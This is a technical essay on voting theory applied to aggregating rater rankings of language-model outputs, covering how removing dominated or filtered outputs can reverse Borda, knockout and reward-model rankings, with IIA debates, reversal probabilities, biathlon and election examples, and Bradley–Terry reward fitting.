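The dominated-winner paradox is the strongest argument for removing dominated candidates first. If z had been removed before Johnson's knockout, z could not have won. Removing all the dominated candidates at least ensures that the winner is not one that every rater considered worse than another available candidate.

The benefit of removing dominated candidates first depends on the rule applied afterwards. Under plurality, the Borda count, Baldwin's rule, Nanson's rule, Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs, a dominated candidate cannot finish first, so removal is not needed to prevent that. Under all of these rules except plurality, removal can also change the order of the remaining candidates. In Johnson's profile, removing z takes three points from x, two from w and one from y, which turns the Borda order x, w, y into a three-way tie.

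The removal has a real benefit in a knockout, but it can also change the winner when no dominated candidate was going to win. Suppose that in Johnson's example y and z meet first, the winner meets w, and the winner of that match meets x. Candidate z eliminates y, w eliminates z, and w then beats x. Without z, y beats w and x beats y, so the winner changes from w to x. Neither w nor x is dominated, and z affected the result only by eliminating y, which w could not beat.

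The paradox also depends heavily on the schedule. A knockout of four candidates has 12 possible schedules if the order of the first two doesn't matter, and only one of those schedules elects z in Johnson's profile. Fishburn found that extreme forms of both this paradox and the reversals caused by removing losers are very unlikely in practice.

For a knockout, removing dominated candidates first seems worth the risk if the raters' full orders are available. It prevents a result that every rater would reject, though it may change which of the undominated candidates wins. But someone who has the full orders could instead use the Borda count or Kemeny's rule on the whole list, and neither can elect a dominated candidate. A knockout is attractive mainly because it needs few comparisons. With eight outputs it needs seven, while comparing every pair would take 28. Those seven comparisons usually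 can't show which outputs are dominated. In Johnson's example, x and z never meet, so a developer with only the results of the three votes would not know that every rater preferred x to z.

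## The dispute over whether removed candidates carry information

Removing D from the Stanford Encyclopedia's profile of 21 raters changes the Borda winner from B to C. One interpretation is that D, a candidate nobody wanted, had been distorting the result. Another is that deleting D discarded evidence of how strongly seven of the raters preferred B to C, since they ranked B first, D second and C third.

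### The case for a defect

If nobody is going to pick z, it seems that z should not decide between x and y. That is the appeal of Arrow's condition, IIA. Maskin, who wants to weaken the condition, nevertheless gives a good example in its favour, loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Share of voters | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump |
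| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Trump wins under plurality with 40 per cent of the vote, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him. Kasich would win if Rubio were removed, so Rubio is a *spoiler* who splits the vote against Trump.

The political scientist William Riker was more worried about the power to choose the alternatives. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that whoever holds this power can often control the outcome, and that outsiders can't tell from the result whether this happened. He concluded that a voting result does not reveal a popular will. Johnson's seven-rater profile is a small example of such control over the outcome, since suitable deletions can make any of the four candidates win.

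According to Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, Arrow's own main reason for requiring independence of irrelevant alternatives was to keep the rule from relying on hidden comparisons of how strongly different people feel. The Borda count routinely relies on such comparisons. One rater who puts x two places above y cancels two raters who put y one place above x, though nothing on the ballots shows that the first rater cares twice as much as each of the others.

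### The case for information

Delemazure and colleagues also give the example that best supports the view that removed candidates carry information. Suppose 51 per cent of voters order x, y, z₁, …, z₁₀₀ and 49 per cent order y, z₁, …, z₁₀₀, x. IIA and majority rule together require x to beat y. But most people would guess that y is the better choice, because the first group ranks y just below x, while the second puts a hundred candidates between them.

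Maskin gives an argument for this guess. It assumes an observer who knows nothing that distinguishes x, y and z. A rater has a utility for each candidate, which is a number for how good the rater finds it, and to the observer every assignment of the three utilities to the three candidates is equally likely. This assumption is called *exchangeability*. Let the utilities be r, t and s, from highest to lowest. If the rater's order is x, z, y, the gap between x and y is r − s. If it is x, y, z, the gap is only r − t. The two orders are equally likely for every r, t and s, so on average the gap is larger when z lies between x and y.

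The argument shows that the gap is larger, but the Borda count treats it as exactly twice as large. Doubling is correct on average if utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since the three candidates' utilities then average ¾, ½ and ¼ from highest to lowest. In the 45/55 profile, x's expected total utility would then exceed y's by 45 × ½ − 55 × ¼ = 8.75, so the Borda count would correctly rank x first.

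Suppose instead that each rater finds one output worth 10, one worth 1 and one worth 0, as might happen if one answer works and the other two fail. The 45 raters gain a total of 450 from having x instead of y, and the 55 gain 495 from having y instead of x, so y is better overall. The Borda count still ranks x first, and deleting z corrects this mistake by putting y first. Exchangeability can hold in both cases, so it doesn't determine which result to trust.

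An alternative is to ask raters how strong their preferences are. Maskin objects that he knows of no way to check the answers, whereas you can test a claimed ranking by offering someone the choice. He adds that voters have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two candidates. This second objection seems weaker for paid raters with no stake in which output wins, though they may still use a rating scale differently from one another.

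### Maskin's weaker condition

Maskin's replacement for IIA is *modified independence of irrelevant alternatives* (MIIA). If every rater has x and y in the same order in two profiles on the same list, with the same number of candidates between them in both, then the collective order of x and y must also be the same in both. Arrow's condition is stricter because it requires this even when the number of candidates between x and y differs. Maskin proposed a similar condition earlier, in *A modified version of Arrow's IIA condition* (2020).

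MIIA still rules out vote-splitting. Maskin treats a candidate who doesn't run as one whom every voter ranks last. If Rubio drops out, his supporters' order changes from Rubio, Kasich, Trump to Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Rubio isn't between Kasich and Trump in either order, so MIIA requires the collective order of Kasich and Trump to stay the same. Plurality rule changes that order, so it violates MIIA.

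A runoff between the top two can also violate it. If Rubio has 35 per cent and Kasich 25, Kasich is eliminated before the runoff and Trump beats Rubio. If Rubio is instead moved to the bottom of every ranking, Kasich wins outright with 60 per cent.

In the 45/55 profile, by contrast, z lies between x and y for 45 raters, so MIIA permits the reversal. A defender of IIA could complain that y, like Kasich, wins or loses depending on whether a hopeless third candidate is on the list. Maskin answers that z is never ranked first and therefore takes no first places from y. That distinguishes the two cases, but it won't satisfy someone who objects to any influence from a third candidate.

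His theorem is that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies MIIA and these five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a collective order for every possible profile.
- **Anonymity.** It treats all raters alike.
- **Neutrality.** It treats all candidates alike.
- **Positive responsiveness.** If x rises relative to y in some raters' orders, x doesn't fall relative to y collectively, and a tie between them breaks in favour of x.
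- **Ranking consistency.** If separate groups of raters all produce the same collective order without ties, the candidate at the top of it also comes first when the groups merge.

*Continuous* here means that if the shares of raters holding each order change gradually, the collective order of x and y can't switch without passing through a tie. Maskin assumes a continuum of raters so that the shares can change gradually. He notes that nearly every rule in use meets all the conditions except MIIA, so MIIA is the condition that excludes most of them.

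The proof shows why the steps are equal. Let a third of the raters hold each of the orders x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Suppose the rule put x above y. Renaming x as y, y as z and z as x gives back the same three orders, so the rule would also put y above z and z above x, which is impossible. The same argument rules out y above x, so x and y tie. In this profile, two thirds of the raters have x one place above y and one third have y two places above x. Under MIIA, the ranking of x and y depends only on these shares, so any profile with the same shares must produce a tie. A two-place preference therefore counts exactly twice as much as a one-place preference.

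This is elegant, but the factor of two comes from symmetry, not from evidence about how much raters care. The conditions don't involve utilities, so the theorem still yields the Borda count when the three outputs have utilities of 10, 1 and 0.

With three candidates, the theorem needs ranking consistency, even though the condition looks harmless. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed three-candidate rules that satisfy MIIA and the other usual conditions but can differ greatly from the Borda count. Maskin quotes one that fails only ranking consistency. When 20 per cent of raters put x two places above y, 40 per cent put x one place above y, and 40 per cent put y two places above x, the Borda count gives a tie, while Gendler's rule puts y ahead.

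Gendler (2024) proved in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* that this freedom disappears with four or more candidates. The only rules that then satisfy MIIA, unrestricted domain, anonymity and neutrality are the Borda count, the reversed Borda count and a permanent tie, even with a finite number of raters. Of these, only the Borda count respects unanimous preferences. So anyone who wants to rank eight model outputs and accepts all these conditions has to use the Borda count.

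### What pairwise votes leave out

Saari defends the Borda count on other grounds, arguing that pairwise votes discard the fact that each rater's order is consistent. In *Connecting and Resolving Sen's and Arrow's Theorems*, he gives an example of three raters with the orders a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. They prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 2 to 1.

Three raters who rank the candidates abc, bca and cab produce the same pairwise totals as a panel of three confused raters. Two of the confused raters prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and the third has the opposite preference on every pair. A cycle is a fair result for the confused panel, because two of its three members hold that cycle. But any rule that treats raters alike and looks at each pair separately must give both panels the same result. Saari therefore blames the cycle on the method of counting. He extends the criticism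 to the Condorcet winner as a standard, and recommends trusting the ranking of the whole list.

The problem with this argument is that Borda scores are sums of the same pairwise totals, so they can't distinguish the two panels either. Each candidate gets three points in both. Saari is right that a confused rater's preferences can't be scored by place, because they have no first or last place. But the Borda count cancels the cycle by adding up the pairwise results. It doesn't recover the information he says pairwise votes lose.

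Saari has a better argument on the separate question of whether it should cancel. A 2000 *SIAM News* article by Dana Mackenzie, quoted on the critical web page *Prof. Donald G. Saari and his (sometimes wrong or wrongheaded) statements*, describes the question as a choice about ties. Everyone Saari asked agreed that three raters whose orders are rotations of one another should produce a tie. Perhaps two raters with exactly opposite orders should too. Rules that give points for places produce the first tie, rules based on pairwise votes produce the second, and only the Borda count belongs to both families.

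However, the first tie in Saari's example disappears if c is deleted, because the three raters prefer a to b by 2 to 1. Someone who accepts the three-way tie has to explain why the same ballots should favour a once a filter has dropped c. Saari's position implies that the result on the full list is better evidence. In *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, the philosopher Mathias Risse rejects the claim that such arguments establish that the Borda count is superior to majority methods.

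### Ten more copies of z

The strength of the intensity argument depends on which candidates are on the list. Suppose the 45/55 profile gains ten trivial variants of z, which every rater places right next to z. The 45 raters now have eleven candidates between x and y, so each gives x twelve points more than y. The Borda lead of x grows from 35 points to 45 × 12 − 55 = 485, although no rater has changed their opinion of x or y. With these variants on the list, 8 raters who rank x first and y last would outweigh 92 who rank y first and x second, by 96 points to 92.

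The same doubt applies to the example with a hundred candidates between y and x. A hundred different answers there would give a lot of information about how bad the second group finds x, but a hundred rewordings of one answer would give hardly more than a single candidate.

Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for several outputs sampled from one model in the same way, before anyone has read them. It no longer fits what a developer knows once they can see that eleven of the outputs are nearly identical. Maskin defends the assumption for a society that chooses a rule before it knows which alternatives will arise. This defense supports adopting the Borda count in general, but gives little reason to trust its result on a list that visibly contains many near-copies.

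Delemazure and colleagues tested how much the extra candidates help. For each pair, they divided the total utility of the better candidate by that of the candidate a rule preferred, and called this ratio *pairwise distortion*. A ratio of 1 means that no utility was lost. For each setting, they generated 10,000 profiles of 30 voters and up to 15 candidates, using random utilities, random positions on a plane, or real ratings of bars.

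As the list grew, the Borda count's average distortion fell below pairwise majority's, while plurality's rose. So the positions of other candidates carried usable information on average. The gain was small because pairwise majority's distortion was already close to 1. But the Borda count did worse than pairwise majority when voters and candidates lay at random points on a line.

The worst cases on a line are far more lopsided. Pairwise majority has a distortion of at most 3. With m candidates, the Borda count can achieve a distortion of (m + 1)/(m − 1) if the extra candidates are in helpful positions, but its distortion can reach 2m − 1 if they are in harmful ones. For eight candidates, these figures are about 1.3 and 15.

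Extra candidates can distort the result when many of them are near-duplicates. In one example, six extra candidates are in almost the same position as x, and seven voters are close by. These voters rank the six first, then x, then y, which is far away. The eighth voter, roughly halfway between x and y, ranks y first and x last. Each of the seven gives x one point more than y, and the eighth gives y seven points more than x. The two candidates tie, even though seven voters strongly prefer x and only one barely prefers y. If an adversary may choose the extra candidates, Delemazure and colleagues advise, "better stick to IIA".

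### What sticking to IIA would take

That advice works for a single pair but not for a whole ranking, because pairwise majorities can form a cycle and Arrow's theorem leaves only dictatorships, which neither side recommends. Critics of reversals therefore have to let other candidates have some influence on how a pair is ranked, and the practical disagreement is over how much influence to allow and from which candidates.

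Under the Borda count, reversals can happen even when the raters have a stable collective order, so the dispute cannot be avoided by attributing every reversal to the lack of one. In the 45/55 profile, x and y reverse although y is the Condorcet winner and deleting candidates never changes the majority order of those that remain.

A more careful version would look instead at the circular part of the margins, because the Borda count cannot produce a reversal without it. *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count* (Zwicker, 1991) measures this part for three candidates by adding the margins around the loop, and calls the total *spin*. In the 45/55 profile, the margins of x over z, z over y and y over x are 100, −10 and 10, so the spin is 100. Each rater contributes either 1 or −1, so 100 raters cannot produce a higher spin.

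But 100 raters who all order x, z, y also have a spin of 100, and no deletion could reverse their order. As Zwicker explains, even a single consistent order has a circular part, but the differences in Borda score are large enough to mask it. So high spin alone doesn't mean the raters lack a stable order. With three candidates, a Borda reversal shows only that the Borda count and the majority disagree about a pair. The hopeful claim does hold for Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs, if tied majorities are set aside.

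### What each side would advise

Maskin's and Saari's arguments both suggest that developers should score the full list and remove rejected outputs only from the finished ranking. An output that breaks a safety rule can still help show how far apart a rater thinks two acceptable outputs are.

A strict follower of Arrow would always prune before aggregating the rankings, because a rejected output's position should not affect how the others rank. Pruning first makes the result independent of rejected outputs, but under the Borda count it still depends on every output the filter keeps.

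Riker's worry leads to a third policy, which is to prune only by a rule fixed before anyone sees the orders. This stops a developer from choosing deletions to suit a favourite, but reversals can still happen by accident, such as when a fixed length limit changes the winner.

The policies conflict most over outputs that are unacceptable but distinct from the rest, and least over near-duplicates. Someone who infers the intensity of a preference from the number of candidates between x and y has good reason to remove trivial copies, because they inflate that number. A fixed rule is the safest way to decide what counts as a trivial copy.

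## How often reversals occur: computed probabilities, simulations and recorded rankings

The choice between scoring outputs before or after filtering matters only when the two procedures give different results. Two survivors can swap places somewhere in the list, the winner can lose first place, or the whole order can reverse, as in the seven-rater profile. With four candidates and one removal, a standard random model gives rates of 22, 10 and 0.4 per cent respectively for these events under the Borda count. Whether reversals are rare therefore depends on which kind one counts.

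### Two ways to draw a profile at random

In the *impartial culture*, each rater independently picks an order at random, with every order equally likely. In the *impartial anonymous culture*, the model behind the failure rates for Baldwin's rule quoted earlier, every possible tally of how many raters hold each order is equally likely. With two raters and two candidates, the raters can both prefer a, both prefer b, or disagree. These outcomes have chances of 25, 25 and 50 per cent under the first model, and one third each under the second. Lopsided panels are therefore more common under the second model.

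Among 1,000 raters in the impartial culture, a typical head-to-head result is about 516 to 484, so the candidates' order is due to chance. Few people, if any, think real raters behave this way. Brandt, Geist and Strobel (2016), in *Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes*, treat both models as worst-case estimates because paradoxes are usually more common under them than under other models.

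Fishburn used the impartial culture for his simulations of the Borda count in *Paradoxes of Voting*, according to Brandt and colleagues. He judged the extreme forms very unlikely, but that judgment does not cover milder ones. In a footnote he called it "tempting to suggest" that more surprising paradoxes are less likely to occur, and later exact calculations fit that remark well.

### One candidate fewer

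Kamwa and Merlin calculated what happens in the impartial culture, with a very large number of raters, when one of four candidates is removed. Their "limited voting" gives one point to each candidate that a rater places first or second, on both the full list and the shorter one.

| Event after one removal | Borda | Plurality | Limited voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the three survivors changes | 22.0% | 41.1% | 52.5% |
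| Winner loses first place | 10.2% | 21.8% | 30.6% |
| Winner falls to last place | 0.8% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| Order exactly inverts | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.2% |

The first and last rows are averages over all four positions the removed candidate can hold. The two rows about the winner exclude the case where the winner is removed. Kamwa and Merlin also prove that, for four candidates in this model, the Borda count preserves the order of the remaining candidates more often than any other scoring rule.

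In this model, removing the bottom candidate changes the Borda order of the others more often than removing one from the middle, although it looks like the most cautious kind of pruning. With four candidates, the order of the survivors stays the same 72 per cent of the time when the first or last is removed, and 84 per cent of the time when the second or third is. If the last candidate is removed, the survivors are first, second and third, which makes two pairs of neighbours, and neighbours tend to have close scores. If the third is removed, the second and fourth become neighbours, but the gap between their scores was already larger.

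Kamwa and Merlin also consider a committee of the two highest scorers from which one member resigns. Similarly, a developer might keep the best two of four outputs and then find that one fails a safety check. If the developer rescores the three remaining outputs with the Borda count, the fourth-placed output is chosen as the replacement instead of the third-placed one in 12 per cent of cases if the winner failed, and in 13 per cent if the runner-up did. Under plurality, the figures are 21 and 23 per cent. Rescoring can also displace the output that passed, which happens under the Borda count in 1.9 per cent of cases if the winner failed and in 0.2 per cent if the runner-up did.

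### Pairs, gaps and the number of removals

In 1980 and 1981, William Gehrlein and Fishburn calculated how often reversals occur at the opposite extreme, when all but two candidates are removed. Kamwa and Merlin report the results. With three candidates in the impartial culture, the Borda winner loses head to head to the runner-up in 14.7 per cent of cases and to the last-placed candidate in 3.1 per cent. Under plurality, the figures are 24.5 and 9.9 per cent. The 0.4 per cent in the table above is low largely because three remaining candidates, rather than two, have to change places together.

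For four candidates, Gehrlein and Fishburn's figures can be set beside sums of the probabilities that Kamwa and Merlin calculated. The table shows how often a pair swaps under the Borda count:

| Places on the full list | One other candidate leaves | Both others leave |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Second and third | 15.7% | 23.3% |
| First and third | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| First and fourth | 0.4% | 2.0% |

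By symmetry, the third and fourth candidates swap as often as the first and second, and the second and fourth swap as often as the first and third. These rates don't depend on which other candidate is removed first. For example, the top two swap in 13.0 per cent of cases whether the third or the fourth is removed.

This happens because each margin combines a difference in strength with a circular part, which stops cancelling when a candidate is removed. On the centred scale, the difference in strength between two candidates counts once for every candidate on the list, so it contributes a quarter less to their gap when one of four leaves. In the impartial culture with many raters, the circular part is independent of the scores, so the removed candidate's own rank does not affect whether a given pair swaps. Each further removal reduces the contribution of strength again and leaves more of the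 circular part uncancelled. Small gaps are easier to reverse because they reflect only a small difference in strength.

Removing more losing candidates can make the winner less likely to lose first place, because fewer rivals remain. With four candidates, the winner loses first place in 10.2 per cent of cases after one loser is removed and in 9.8 per cent after two are removed, averaged over the possible choices of losers to remove.

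The same reasoning extends to longer lists. Suppose a filter that takes no account of the raters' orders removes k of m outputs and leaves s. If one rater has two survivors d places apart on the short list, they are on average d(m + 1)/(s + 1) places apart on the full list. This determines how closely the old and new gaps are correlated. With many raters, the share of surviving pairs that swap is then

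(1/π) × arcsin √(k / (m(s + 1))).

For one removal from four outputs, this gives 8.0 per cent, the average of the middle column above over all six pairs. For eight outputs, it gives the figures below. The last column shows the lead in Borda points at which the chance of two outputs swapping falls to 5 per cent, with 100 raters.

| Outputs removed from eight | Surviving pairs that swap | Lead needed, in points |
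|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 7 |
| 2 | 6.1% | 11 |
| 4 | 10.2% | 19 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 33 |

These leads are far smaller than those needed to guarantee that the order survives, which are more than 100 points per removal, because the random raters' effects on a gap mostly cancel out. But a two-point lead disappears about a third of the time after a single removal.

Removing one of eight outputs is unlikely to reverse any given pair of the remaining seven; the chance is about 4% on average. But those seven outputs form 21 pairs, so each removal reverses an average of 0.84 pairs. A reversal is therefore more likely to affect a developer who uses the whole ranking than one who compares two particular outputs.

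### Any set of losers

Brandt and colleagues asked more broadly whether removing *some* set of losers would change the winner, which they call the *agenda contraction paradox*. With four candidates and one winner there are seven such sets, so the paradox is bound to be more common than a change caused by one given removal. In the impartial anonymous culture with 1,000 voters and four candidates, it affected the Borda count in about a third of profiles and Copeland's rule in about 9 per cent. MaxiMin, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is best, has a rate of about 16 per cent in very large electorates.

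Copeland's rule does well partly because it often returns several tied winners. It also always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, as MaxiMin does, and under any rule with this property, removing losers cannot change that winner. The Borda count lacks this property, and its reversal rate reached 84 per cent in simulations with 50 or 51 voters and up to ten candidates.

That figure is alarming if someone is choosing which outputs to remove to help a favourite, but it greatly overstates the risk from a single length limit, which removes one particular set of outputs.

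The results differ under more realistic models. In the *Mallows model*, there is one true order and each voter reports a noisy version of it. Brandt and colleagues chose a high level of noise, but the paradox still disappeared for every rule they tested as the number of voters grew. They also placed voters and candidates at random points on a plane, so that voters disagreed because they wanted different things. In that model the paradox disappeared for the other rules, but its rate under the Borda count never fell below 20 per cent.

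How many raters to hire depends partly on why they disagree. If they share a standard and make independent mistakes, a larger panel makes reversals less likely, because the gaps between outputs grow faster than the noise. If they want different things, such as brevity and detail, adding raters only measures their disagreement more precisely.

### Two biathlon titles

Reversals also occur in recorded rankings. In the women's pursuit of the 2014/15 Biathlon World Cup, which had seven races, Kaisa Mäkäräinen finished with 348 points and Darya Domracheva with 347. Ekaterina Glazyrina was tenth with 190. Four years later, officials annulled Glazyrina's results because of doping violations. As Kondratev and colleagues recount, this moved Domracheva from thirteenth to twelfth in the second race and gave her one more point. That tied her with Mäkäräinen, and she won the tie-break with four race wins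 to Mäkäräinen's two. BelTA, the Belarusian state news agency, reported in March 2019 that Domracheva had received the trophy.

If each race counts as a rater, Glazyrina was a dominated candidate, because Mäkäräinen had finished ahead of her in all seven races. Domracheva had finished behind Glazyrina only in the second race, where Mäkäräinen came first and Glazyrina second. Annulling Glazyrina's results therefore cut Mäkäräinen's lead over Domracheva in that race by one place. This hurt Mäkäräinen, as removing a dominated candidate usually hurts the candidate that dominates it.

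The point scale also contributed to the reversal. Biathlon gives six points more for first place than for second, but only one more for twelfth than for thirteenth. Mäkäräinen's finishing places add up to 25 and Domracheva's to 28, so if points had fallen in equal steps, as in a Borda count, Mäkäräinen would have led by three points. Removing Glazyrina would have cut the lead to two, and Mäkäräinen would have kept the title.

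A similar case in the overall women's standings for 2013/14 ended differently. Mäkäräinen finished the season five points ahead of Tora Berger. After Olga Zaitseva was disqualified from nine competitions, the recalculated totals put Berger four points ahead. The IBU, the sport's international federation, awarded two trophies because nobody could recreate the circumstances that the two athletes would have faced in the last competitions. Deleting a bad output from existing rankings can raise the same problem if seeing it changed how raters judged the others.

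The two cases show that removing a third competitor can change who wins a real title. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because people write about recalculations mainly when the winner changes.

### Elections and other recorded preferences

Estimating how often reversals occur requires a collection of rankings that were not selected for being unusual. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) rescored 421 United States elections from 2004 to 2023. None had used the Borda count, but the voters had ranked the candidates. Fox and Bruyns counted a *spoiler effect* whenever removing some set of losers would change the winner, which is essentially the event that Brandt and colleagues studied. They checked every such set in the 396 elections with ten or fewer candidates.

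Many voters had ranked only some of the candidates, so the rate depends on how a rule scores the blanks. Three of the five variants use Borda's equal steps and differ only in this. With three candidates, on a scale of 3, 2 and 1, they treat a ballot that lists one name as follows:

| Variant | Listed candidate | Each unlisted candidate | Elections with a spoiler effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged | 3 | 1.5 | 4.3% |
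| Untreated | 3 | 0 | 3.3% |
| Modified | 1 | 0 | 9.6% |

The other two variants, which give larger steps near the top and average the points for the blanks, had rates of 4.8 and 5.1 per cent. The treatment of blanks thus affected the rates more than the point scale did, and this problem doesn't arise when raters order every output.

One of the elections shows how the treatment of blanks can produce a reversal. In the 2022 race for District 6 of the Alaska House of Representatives, Sarah Vance had 52 per cent of the first places, but under the averaged variant Louis Flora beats her by 92.5 points. The third candidate, Ginger Bryant, was ranked between them on 2,118 ballots that put Flora first and 318 that put Vance first, so removing her takes 1,800 points from Flora's lead. Her removal also reduces the advantage that a ballot listing only Vance or only Flora gives that candidate over the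 other, from 1.5 points to 1. Vance had 3,907 such ballots and Flora had 1,708, so Flora regains 1,099.5 points. Flora's lead of 92.5 points becomes a deficit of 608, and Vance wins. Under the untreated variant, Vance wins with or without Bryant, so no reversal occurs.

The 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president was close enough that removing a candidate reverses the order of the other two under all five variants. With 4, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place and blanks averaged, Crowley beats Richards by 502,979.5 points to 501,382, a lead of about 0.3 per cent. Without Van Bramer, the third candidate, Richards wins by 92,222 to 91,153.

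Brandt and colleagues found a similar rate in PrefLib, a public library of recorded preferences. Of its 314 profiles with strict orders, 17 (5.4 per cent) showed the agenda contraction paradox under the Borda count, three under Copeland's rule and one under MaxiMin. The rate for the Borda count was thus roughly one in twenty in two different kinds of records, compared with one in three in the random model.

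Cycles probably account for part of the difference. In the impartial anonymous culture, 6.25 per cent of profiles with just three candidates have no Condorcet winner, compared with two of the 421 elections, or about 0.5 per cent. The share was about the same in a far larger collection that other researchers derived from Netflix film ratings, where roughly 54,650 of 11 million four-candidate profiles had no Condorcet winner.

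The paradox occurred under the Borda count in 54,620 (99.9 per cent) of the 54,650 Netflix profiles available to Brandt and colleagues. This figure can't be taken as the rate for the full Netflix collection, because they had access only to the profiles without a Condorcet winner. In such a profile, another candidate beats or ties with the Borda winner head to head, so removing every candidate except those two changes the result. The paradox therefore always occurs when there is a sole Borda winner, and the 30 exceptions must have had tied winners.

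The election figures probably understate how often reversals occur. Fox and Bruyns left out the 25 elections with more than ten candidates because there were too many sets to check, and long lists leave more room for reversals. They also recorded only changes of winner. Swaps further down the list would be more common, and these matter when a developer uses every pair of outputs.

### Raters with similar outputs in front of them

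Outputs that one model gave to one prompt can be nearly the same, whereas voters choosing a mayor usually see large differences between the candidates, which campaigns point out. If raters cannot tell the outputs apart, their orders are close to random, so the impartial culture describes them fairly well, though it describes elections poorly. Swaps would then be common, but each would do little damage because the outputs involved are about equally good.

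The more worrying case is a pair of outputs whose totals are close because raters have strong, opposing preferences about how they differ. Neither random orders nor election ballots show how often this happens on a panel of raters.

Kamwa and Merlin's probabilities also call for caution because they assume a very large number of raters, while a prompt may get only three or five. With three outputs and fewer than five raters, a strict reversal under the Borda count cannot happen, so the limiting figure of 14.7 per cent is far too high. Small panels produce ties instead, and a removal can create or break one. With an even number of raters, two outputs can also tie in a pairwise majority vote. In Brandt and colleagues' simulations with six candidates, the paradox affected Copeland's rule in 44 per cent of profiles with 50 voters and in 26 per cent with 51.

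Dominated outputs are also common when the panel is small. If five raters order eight outputs at random, all five will agree on the order of 1.75 pairs on average, whereas 1,000 random raters will almost never all agree on the order of any pair. The large-electorate probabilities therefore don't apply to a filter that removes only dominated outputs. The biathlon pursuit is closer to that situation than any of the random electorates, because it had seven races and its tenth-placed athlete was dominated.

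## What theory says about reward models trained on filtered comparisons

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually fit a reward model to choices between pairs of outputs rather than adding up Borda points. Under idealized conditions, the fitted model still ranks outputs by a form of the Borda count, so pruning some outputs can also reverse its ranking of the rest.

In the *Bradley–Terry model*, the scores r(a) and r(b) that a reward model gives two outputs determine the chance that a rater prefers a to b:

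σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

An output has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred to one with the same score, about 73 per cent if its score is 1 higher and about 88 per cent if its score is 2 higher. These chances depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each choice adds a cost, called the *Bradley–Terry loss*:

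log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

The loss for a comparison is close to zero when the winner scores much higher than the loser, and it grows steadily as the loser's score rises above the winner's. When raters disagree about a pair, no scores give a low loss on all their choices, so training produces a compromise.

### Why the fitted order is a Borda order

The compromise has a simple description under three assumptions. Each output has its own score, which training can set freely. There are enough comparisons to show exactly how often raters prefer each output to each other one. And both outputs in every comparison come independently from the same distribution, the *comparison pool*. The Borda score of an output y relative to the pool is then

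Borda(y) = E[P(y preferred to y′)], with y′ drawn from the pool.

This is how often y wins against a random opponent, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. If every output has an equal share of the pool, this win rate ranks outputs exactly as the ordinary Borda count does.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that the fitted scores rank outputs by this Borda score:

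1. Raise r(y) slightly. The average cost changes at a rate equal to y's share of the pool times the difference between y's predicted win rate and its actual win rate.
2. At the lowest possible cost, this rate is zero for every output. Each output's predicted win rate therefore equals its actual one, Borda(y).
3. An output with score t has a predicted win rate equal to the average of σ(t − r(y′)) over the pool. This function is the same for every output and rises with t, so the output with the higher Borda score also has the higher fitted score.

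Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the result to preference training in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They were studying *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the raters' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as which rater is choosing. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation in step 2 back to a 1929 article on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo, and credit a 2009 article by Anderson and colleagues with the version closest to their own.

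Without the assumption about the pool, some outputs may mostly face weak opponents. The fit corrects for this, so its ranking can differ from a ranking by win rate.

Many developers also replace the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Halpern and colleagues note that the fitted model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks outputs by their number of majority victories. If all outputs have equal shares and no vote is tied, removing one output changes the difference between two others' victory counts by at most one. This can create or break a tie between them but can't reverse their order. Removing two outputs can reverse it.

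### How much of the pool an output takes up

Pruning changes the comparison pool. The effect on two survivors, a and b, follows from the definition of the Borda score:

Borda(a) − Borda(b) = (share of a + share of b) × (P(a preferred to b) − ½) + the sum of (share of c) × (P(a preferred to c) − P(b preferred to c)) over every other output c.

Take Maskin's profile again, in which 45 raters order x, z, y and 55 order y, x, z. Raters prefer x to y 45 per cent of the time, x to z always, and y to z 55 per cent of the time. If z has a share q of the pool, then

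Borda(x) − Borda(y) = −0.05(1 − q) + 0.45q = 0.5q − 0.05.

So x scores above y exactly when z makes up more than 10 per cent of the pool. It doesn't matter how x and y divide the rest. The size of the fitted lead does depend on that division, and these are the values when x and y have equal shares:

| Share of z in the pool | Fitted lead of x over y |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 |
| 5% | −0.10 |
| 10% | 0 |
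| 20% | +0.21 |
| 33⅓% | +0.53 |
| 50% | +1.00 |

When each of the three pairs makes up one third of the comparisons, the fitted model predicts that 63 per cent of raters prefer x to y and 82 per cent prefer x to z. The actual figures are 45 and 100 per cent. The two errors cancel in x's overall win rate, which is all the fit has to match. Without z, the model fits the one remaining pair exactly, and x's lead over y is ln(45/55), or about −0.20.

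In the ordinary Borda count, a candidate is either on the list or off it. In reward training, an output also has a share of the pool, and a filter can reverse an order by changing that share, even if it removes no distinct answer. Suppose a developer samples 20 outputs for a prompt and gets ten versions of x, nine of y and a single z. Suppose also that raters treat versions of the same answer as equal. Then z has 5 per cent of the pool, and y scores above x. A near-duplicate filter that keeps one version of each answer raises z's share to a third, which puts x above y.

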